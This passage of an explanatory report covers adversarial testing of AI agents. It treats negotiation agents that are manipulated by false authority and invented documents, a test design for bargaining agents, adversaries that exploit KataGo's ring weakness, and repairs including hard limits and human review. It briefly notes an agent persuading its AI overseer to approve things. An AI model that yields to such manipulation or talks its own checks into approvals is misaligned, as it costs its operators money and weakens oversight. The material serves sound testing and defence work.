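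Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached more deals but gained less from each one than other agents, while dominant agents gained more. A tester who looks only at completed deals may therefore pick the wrong agent. Suppose a friendly agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains $20 on each deal, while a dominant one closes 60% and gains $26. The dominant agent gains more per deal, but it averages $15.60 per negotiation, against $18 for the friendly one.

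Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent are usually enough to produce the same winner at least 95% of the time. That is a useful guide for ranking agents, but a high rank, like a high game rating, doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit.

### Which side decides

A company might try to protect an agent that controls money by filtering out persuasive messages, or by choosing an agent that is better at refusing. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent asking for money or the agent holding it matters more to the outcome. In their game, a holder is given $100 and told to keep as much as possible, while a requester tries to raise money for a cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against each other in 1,049 games.

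The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the identity of the requester only 2%. Three holders that never lost and two that the researchers had trained to persuade accounted for much of the gap. Without those five agents, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation and the requester's 4%.

The outcome often depended on the first reply, so a tester can learn a good deal from it. Holders that usually refused the opening request lost the least overall, although some that rarely refused it also lost little because they gave only small amounts. When a holder's first concession was $5 or less, the holder went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when it was more than $50.

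Training changed this behaviour. Sadab and colleagues trained one small model on 8,000 persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals, and the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. A company that trains a sales assistant like this could make it easy to exploit without noticing, because a standard safety test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation isn't harmful. Sadab and colleagues trained another small model to imitate two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

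Attackers may matter more than the 2% figure suggests, because the rules banned requesters from using threats or deception, which a real attacker would probably try, and none of the requesters trained against a particular holder. The game also rewards a holder that refuses every request, whereas a shop that did so would have no sales.

### A bargaining test

A company can combine the useful parts of these studies in its own test. It should first set a reservation price, which is the lowest price at which the agent may sell or the highest at which it may buy. Suppose an agent sells refurbished laptops with a list price of $500 and a reservation price of $420. The company freezes the model, its instructions and its tools, and gives the agent a simulated bank account.

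| Counterparty | Behaviour | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer | Asks for a price and will pay up to $480 | Whether the agent still makes good sales |
| Persistent bargainer | Keeps asking for less but doesn't lie | Whether repetition wears the agent down |
| False authority | Claims that someone senior has approved a lower price | Whether the agent confirms the approval |
| False document | Sends an invented quote, invoice or policy | Whether the agent checks it against a separate record |
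| Returning customer | Asks for a refund, credit or free extra after the sale | Whether the agent gives back what it earned |

The company should pay the people who play the dishonest buyers according to how far they push the price down. If each receives an hourly wage plus half of every dollar below $420, a sale at $320 earns a bonus of $50. This would help prevent the boredom that set in among Anthropic's staff. The company should also pay a larger bonus for a method that someone else can repeat.

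For each completed sale,

loss = the larger of 0 and (reservation price − money the seller keeps)

The money the seller keeps is the price minus any refund, credit or free extra. Subtracting all of these prevents an agent from passing the test by giving refunds instead of discounts, which happened to some extent in Project Vend.

A profit on one sale should not cancel a loss on another. Suppose the agent sells 95 laptops at $450 and five at $100. The average price is $432.50, which is above the $420 minimum, but each of the five cheap sales loses $320, an average loss of $16 over all 100 sales. If those five buyers used the same trick and everyone else learned it, the average loss would rise to $320. The company should therefore report the average loss, the largest loss and the number of buyers who caused a loss.

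Some buyers should ask for the same laptop honestly, so that the company can separate manipulation from poor judgement. If the agent loses an average of $3 per sale to honest buyers and $16 to dishonest ones, manipulation accounts for about $13 of the $16. The other $3 is a pricing problem, which making the agent more suspicious would not fix.

As in the loan test, the company should also count the good customers the agent turns away, meaning honest buyers who were willing to pay at least $420 but left without a laptop. For an agent that buys, the company should repeat the test with the same offers in a different order.

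### Hard limits and better judgement

The simplest way to prevent these losses is to put a limit in ordinary software outside the model. If the checkout rejects any price below $420, a customer can't get a lower one by persuading the agent. Such a limit is easy to test and doesn't change when the company updates the model. Project Vend had a similar limit, because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase. The AI chief executive was not a hard limit, because Claudius could persuade it to approve things.

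But a limit stops only the losses its designers thought of. A minimum price doesn't prevent losses from refunds unless the software counts those too. Timber Hill's program always traded at the prices its rule had set, and the rule itself was the weakness. A fixed minimum can also block sensible deals, such as selling food cheaply the day before it expires. And if customers discover that the agent will always go down to $420, they may all insist on that price, much as applicants game a published scoring rule. The shop would then never make a loss as defined above, but it would earn $30 less on each laptop it used to sell for $450.

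Better judgement could handle more of these cases. Sadab and colleagues' results suggest that training can improve it a great deal, but they also show how easily further training can undo the improvement. Judgement also varies between models given identical instructions, so a company that relies on it has to repeat the whole bargaining test whenever it changes the model. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases for now. Human control also acts as a hard limit, provided that the person checks the facts independently instead of reading the agent's summary of what the customer said.

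For most companies, it makes sense to cap the total damage with hard limits and let the agent bargain within them. The laptop seller could let the agent choose any price above $420, require a person to approve exceptions and refunds, and stop all sales if losses reach $500 in a day. A similar cap on losses in each share would have interrupted the trades against Timber Hill long before they added up to several months of profit. If the seller's cap is too tight, though, a competitor could deliberately cause a small loss to shut the shop for the day.

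The company should run the bargaining test with and without the limits. The run with limits shows how much money is at risk in practice. The run without them shows how often the agent depends on the limits, and so how much the company could lose if someone finds a way around them.

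## Repairing the weakness and testing again

Replaying the old attack is the easiest way to check a repair, but it can be badly misleading. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two attacks to the Go program's training. When Tseng and colleagues reran both attacks on the May 2024 network, one fell from winning 65% of games to 3%, and the other from 91% to none in 200. They then retrained an older adversary against the same network for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, after which it won 75% of its games.

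The owner of a repaired system needs to test it against a new opponent trained against the repaired version. Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs to KataGo this way.

### Training on the known attack

KataGo was originally vulnerable to the cyclic attack of Wang and colleagues, in which an adversary surrounds and captures a huge ring of KataGo's stones. Since December 2022, a few of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions based on this attack. The share rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead.

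Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the December 2023 network. The first learned what they call the gift attack, which sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and this rule blocks the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits a move, a level of search at which the researchers consider it superhuman. KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the repair probably did not create the flaw.

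The second adversary still used rings. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training had closed off many of the alternatives.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The researchers then repeated the process themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Next, they trained the adversary to beat the improved program. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity.

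After nine rounds, the program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, including the original. But a ninth-round adversary that it had never practised against won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary had trained with 26% as much compute as the program.

*Iterated adversarial training* also describes two adversaries trained without access to the intermediate versions, which an outsider would also lack. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other's win rate fell similarly, from 91% to 5%.

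A tester who stopped at round five, six or eight might have wrongly declared KataGo robust, because the adversaries from those rounds did poorly once it used even 16 visits. The ninth adversary later beat all of those versions of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would see these as the same trick and answer each one by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. The program seems to have learned each variant almost separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that such defences need to generalise better and that training needs more variety. Producing the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100) over the nine rounds, compared with 282 for the defence. The researchers think that a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully, but they would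 need a way to find them with less computing.

This repair also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the hardened one in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Doubling a program's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points, as estimated on KataGo's training site, so less than twice the computing should make up the loss. This comparison is rough because the site's ratings come from games with smaller search budgets.

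### A different kind of network

KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so it builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this caused the weakness, since a local method of judging whether stones are safe might fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

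A retrained cyclic adversary beat this transformer program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which amateurs can beat and which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. The transformer was also slower to train than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computation per move.

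The researchers think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation for the weakness. Two copies of a program misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would help. They cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still had trouble with a set of ring positions.

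### What the defences gained

The table shows how the repaired programs did against new adversaries, which used 600 visits a move. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the victim's.

| Repaired program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary won | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
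| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Outsider | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against unprotected KataGo. No new adversary in the table reached 90% with that much search. The three that won more than half their games at 4,096 visits took more computing in total, from 3,671 GPU-days for the larger ring to 7,337 for the ninth-round adversary. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore have needed between 1.7 and 3.3 times as much computing for a less reliable attack.

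Most attackers would not start from nothing, though. The larger ring's 3,671 GPU-days include 3,378 used to train the older adversary it was developed from. If a V100 rents for $1 an hour, the full cost is about $88,000, but someone who already had the older adversary would pay only about $7,000. The transformer's 467% is misleading in the opposite direction, because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training. Retraining the original adversary to beat it took 409 GPU-days.

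Nine rounds of defence gave the program almost no protection when it searched little. After 500 GPU-days of training, one of the outside adversaries was winning more than 60% of games against it at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit unprotected KataGo.

### Giving the new opponent a fair chance

Tseng and colleagues' training runs also show that a retest can go wrong because its result depends heavily on the adversary's starting point. The gift attack came from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, while adversaries that already built rings kept building them. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo made no visible progress in 50 million training steps. A tester should try several starting points before deciding that a repair has worked.

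The victim's settings should also be the same in training and in the final test. Some adversaries won far more often in training than in the test because KataGo chose its moves in a weaker way during training.

Scoring rules can fail too. The gift adversary at first learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the software decided the winner by scoring an unfinished board. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. Counting such games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty cut it to zero. Without those changes, the adversary might have learned to exploit the scoring software instead of KataGo.

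### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these tests. Its training run began using a large new network in April 2026. KataGo has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's undated notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. AI Sensei sells Go analysis based on KataGo, so it has an interest in reporting improvements.

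Neither announcement shows whether a ring would still work. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks. The site varies the networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors results, but none is an adversary trained to beat the others. Tseng and colleagues' 56% figure is for a network from May 2024, and someone would have to attack the current networks to know whether that figure has changed.

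The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after studying it for months. He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points, and received a bonus of 50 million won for each win. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error in the second game and then won a fight in the centre. He seems to have won that game through very good ordinary play rather than an exploit.

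Shin thought KataGo's weakness might be that it is "too perfect" and does not take desperate risks when it is behind. He also said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap. Three games are far too few to tell whether he could, since an evenly matched player would win a three-game series half the time.

### Training against a varied population

If self-play caused the problem with rings, an obvious repair is to train against more varied opponents. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and fight on a partly hidden map. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. MaNa beat a new version in a live game in January 2019.

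MaNa flew a few units into AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar brought its whole army home to deal with them. When he lifted them out, the whole army set off again, though a decent human player would have left a few defenders behind. MaNa then sent the units back. He kept AlphaStar's army moving back and forth while he built the force that beat it.

This version also had to move a camera around the map as a person does, and had trained that way for only a week, so the tactic may not have been the only reason it lost. Still, training in a varied league of its own past and present versions had not prepared AlphaStar for MaNa's drops.

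Later in 2019, DeepMind described a league with dedicated exploiters. It had twelve learners. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The league kept frozen copies of all the learners so that the main agents would not forget how to beat old tricks. DeepMind also reset the exploiters from time to time, which pushed them toward new tricks.

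Main agents met the opponents that troubled them most often. In a simple form of the rule, an agent that beats opponent i in a share wᵢ of games meets it with probability

(1 − wᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1 − w over all opponents)

If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time and picks each in proportion to how often it loses to them, it will play them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games. Picking them evenly would use a third of its games on the opponent it already beats 90% of the time.

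The final version reached the top Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public ladder. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. It may still have had such weaknesses. In the fighting-game experiments described earlier, the best program trained in a similar league still lost 94% of games to a new exploiter.

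The method also takes a lot of computation, because nine of AlphaStar's twelve learners were trained only to improve the other three. Tseng and colleagues think population methods might discover ring attacks in Go and train systems to resist them, but they have not tested this.

### Unpredictable patrols

An opponent can easily study a system that always does the same thing in the same situation, so one possible repair is to make the system less predictable. The theory behind this is clearest for security patrols, where an attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target.

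Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 2 and 1 to an attacker, who gains nothing from attacking a guarded target. If the guard spends a fraction p of the time at the first target and the rest at the second, the attacker's expected gain is 2(1 − p) from attacking the first and p from attacking the second. An attacker who knows p attacks the target with the larger expected gain.

| Time at the first target | Attacker's gain at the first | Attacker's gain at the second | Attacker's best |
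|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guarding the first target two-thirds of the time is best because the attacker's expected gain is then the same for either target. For targets worth a and b, the best share of time to guard the first is a/(a + b), which limits the attacker's expected gain to ab/(a + b).

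The guard has to choose at random each day. A fixed rota of two days at the first target and one at the second has the same proportions, but an attacker who works it out can wait for the third day and gain 2. The estimated values of the targets also have to be roughly right. If the second target is really worth 1.5, guarding the first two-thirds of the time lets the attacker gain 1.00 on average, while guarding it 57% of the time would limit the gain to 0.86.

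Against an attacker who never watches and always goes for the first target, this policy does worse than guarding that target permanently. The attacker gains 0.67 on average instead of zero, which is the tradeoff for protection against other attackers.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in 2007, with a program called ARMOR from the University of Southern California. It drew up random schedules for road checkpoints and dog patrols, weighted by the importance of each target. The US Coast Guard introduced a related system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. PROTECT modeled attackers as sometimes choosing badly.

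Nobody could evaluate these systems by counting attacks, because terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are too rare. ARMOR's developers compared its schedules with simpler random ones in simulation, and pointed to approval from security staff and to weapons found at checkpoints. But the simulations used the same kind of attacker that the program assumed, and the weapons might have turned up under the old schedule too. The Coast Guard's evaluation was better, because it compared patrols from before and after the change. A team playing attackers judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, though that is still an opinion. A harder test would let such a team watch the patrols for several weeks and choose targets to attack, then score those choices.

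Randomness helps only a system that has more than one good option. If KataGo picked at random among moves that all ignored the threatened ring, it would still lose the ring.

### More computing, fixed rules and human review

These repairs leave the trained system alone and change what happens around it.

KataGo loses less often when it searches more. Raising its search budget sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, cut the larger ring's win rate from 75% to 56% and the ninth-round adversary's from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed a larger increase in search to overcome its strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself with a fixed budget. More search doesn't weaken ordinary play, but it takes time. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations within the 20-second limit in its match with Shin. If each variation counts as one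 visit, 65,536 visits would take about 50 seconds. For a system on a live clock, that delay might outweigh the benefit of the extra search.

A fixed rule can stop one attack completely, but it can also forbid the right move, as KataGo's ban on early passing did. Another passing rule later caused the same problem for the nine-round program. One adversary began its games by passing several times. When it played Black, the program could have won at once by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second, but a setting meant to prevent careless passes stopped it. With that setting off, the attack no longer worked when the adversary played Black, although the researchers expect that training would have found another ring.

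Human review looks promising in Go, since Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can find the right defence to these attacks virtually every time, but it is hard to know when to ask for it. Companies often send a person the cases in which the machine is least confident, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning was often above 99% until just before it lost the ring. A reviewer who checked every move instead would sometimes overrule good moves that looked strange, making the program play worse.

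Random checks don't rely on the machine's confidence. Suppose the bank's filter from the start of the report is letting through 90 frauds among 10,000 payments, and a reviewer who can recognise fraud examines 200 payments at random. The reviewer will catch only about two of the 90, too few to protect the bank. But there is an 84% chance of catching at least one, which may be enough to show the bank that fraudsters have found a way through. At four minutes a payment, the checks take more than 13 hours of staff time. The shop also can't wait for the review, so the bank would usually learn of the fraud after paying.

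### Choosing a repair

Which repair to try first depends on the weakness and on what the owner can afford to lose in ordinary use.

| Repair | Where it fits | Cost in ordinary use | What the next opponent should try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the known attack | Attackers will mostly copy a published method | Small if the attack is a tiny share of training | Variants of the same attack |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | The owner can generate many different attacks | Some loss of strength | An attack trained without the intermediate versions |
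| New network design | There is evidence that the design causes the error | A new system to train, perhaps a weaker one | The old attack first, then a retrained one |
| Varied population | Self-play keeps missing the same weakness | Computing spent on opponents that are never used | A new exploiter from outside the population |
| Random choice | Several options are nearly as good | Worse results against opponents who don't adapt | Long observation before attacking |
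| More computing per decision | Extra time reliably corrects the error | Slower answers | Attacks trained against the larger budget |
| Fixed rule | The forbidden action is easy to define | Blocks some correct decisions | Situations where obeying the rule loses |
| Human review | Mistakes are visible and there is time to reverse them | Staff time and delay | Cases that the machine gets wrong with confidence |

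Combining repairs often makes sense. For example, a bank could retrain its filter on recent fraud, cap the loss on any one account and check a random sample by hand. The tester then has to attack all the repairs together, because an opponent may find a weakness in how they interact.

### When to stop

Failed attacks can't prove that a repair is complete, so the owner needs a cost-based rule for when to stop testing. Before testing begins, the owner should estimate what an attack is worth to a realistic opponent and set a testing budget comfortably above that. After each repair, testers train new opponents from several starting points. If one succeeds for less than the attack is worth, the system needs more work. If none succeeds within the budget, testing can stop until the system or its likely opponents change.

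The estimate should separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it. The broker charges $400 for each loan approval and spends $15 on each quote. If he uses 90 quotes, or $1,350, to find false answers that work, and then two quotes for each new client, he clears $370 per client and recovers the $1,350 after four clients. A repair that doubles the cost of finding the answers only delays this to the eighth client, and he has 40 clients. If a repair instead reduces him to one approval for every 30 quotes, each approval costs him $450 and he loses money on every client.

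The published result should describe the successful attack that used the fewest resources, including how often it worked, how much computing the defender used, and what the attacker started with. For KataGo's May 2024 network, the report could say, "An adversary won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The adversary took 3,671 GPU-days in all, or 293 starting from an earlier adversary." If every attack fails, the tester should report the resources each one used and whether the same method had beaten the system before the repair.
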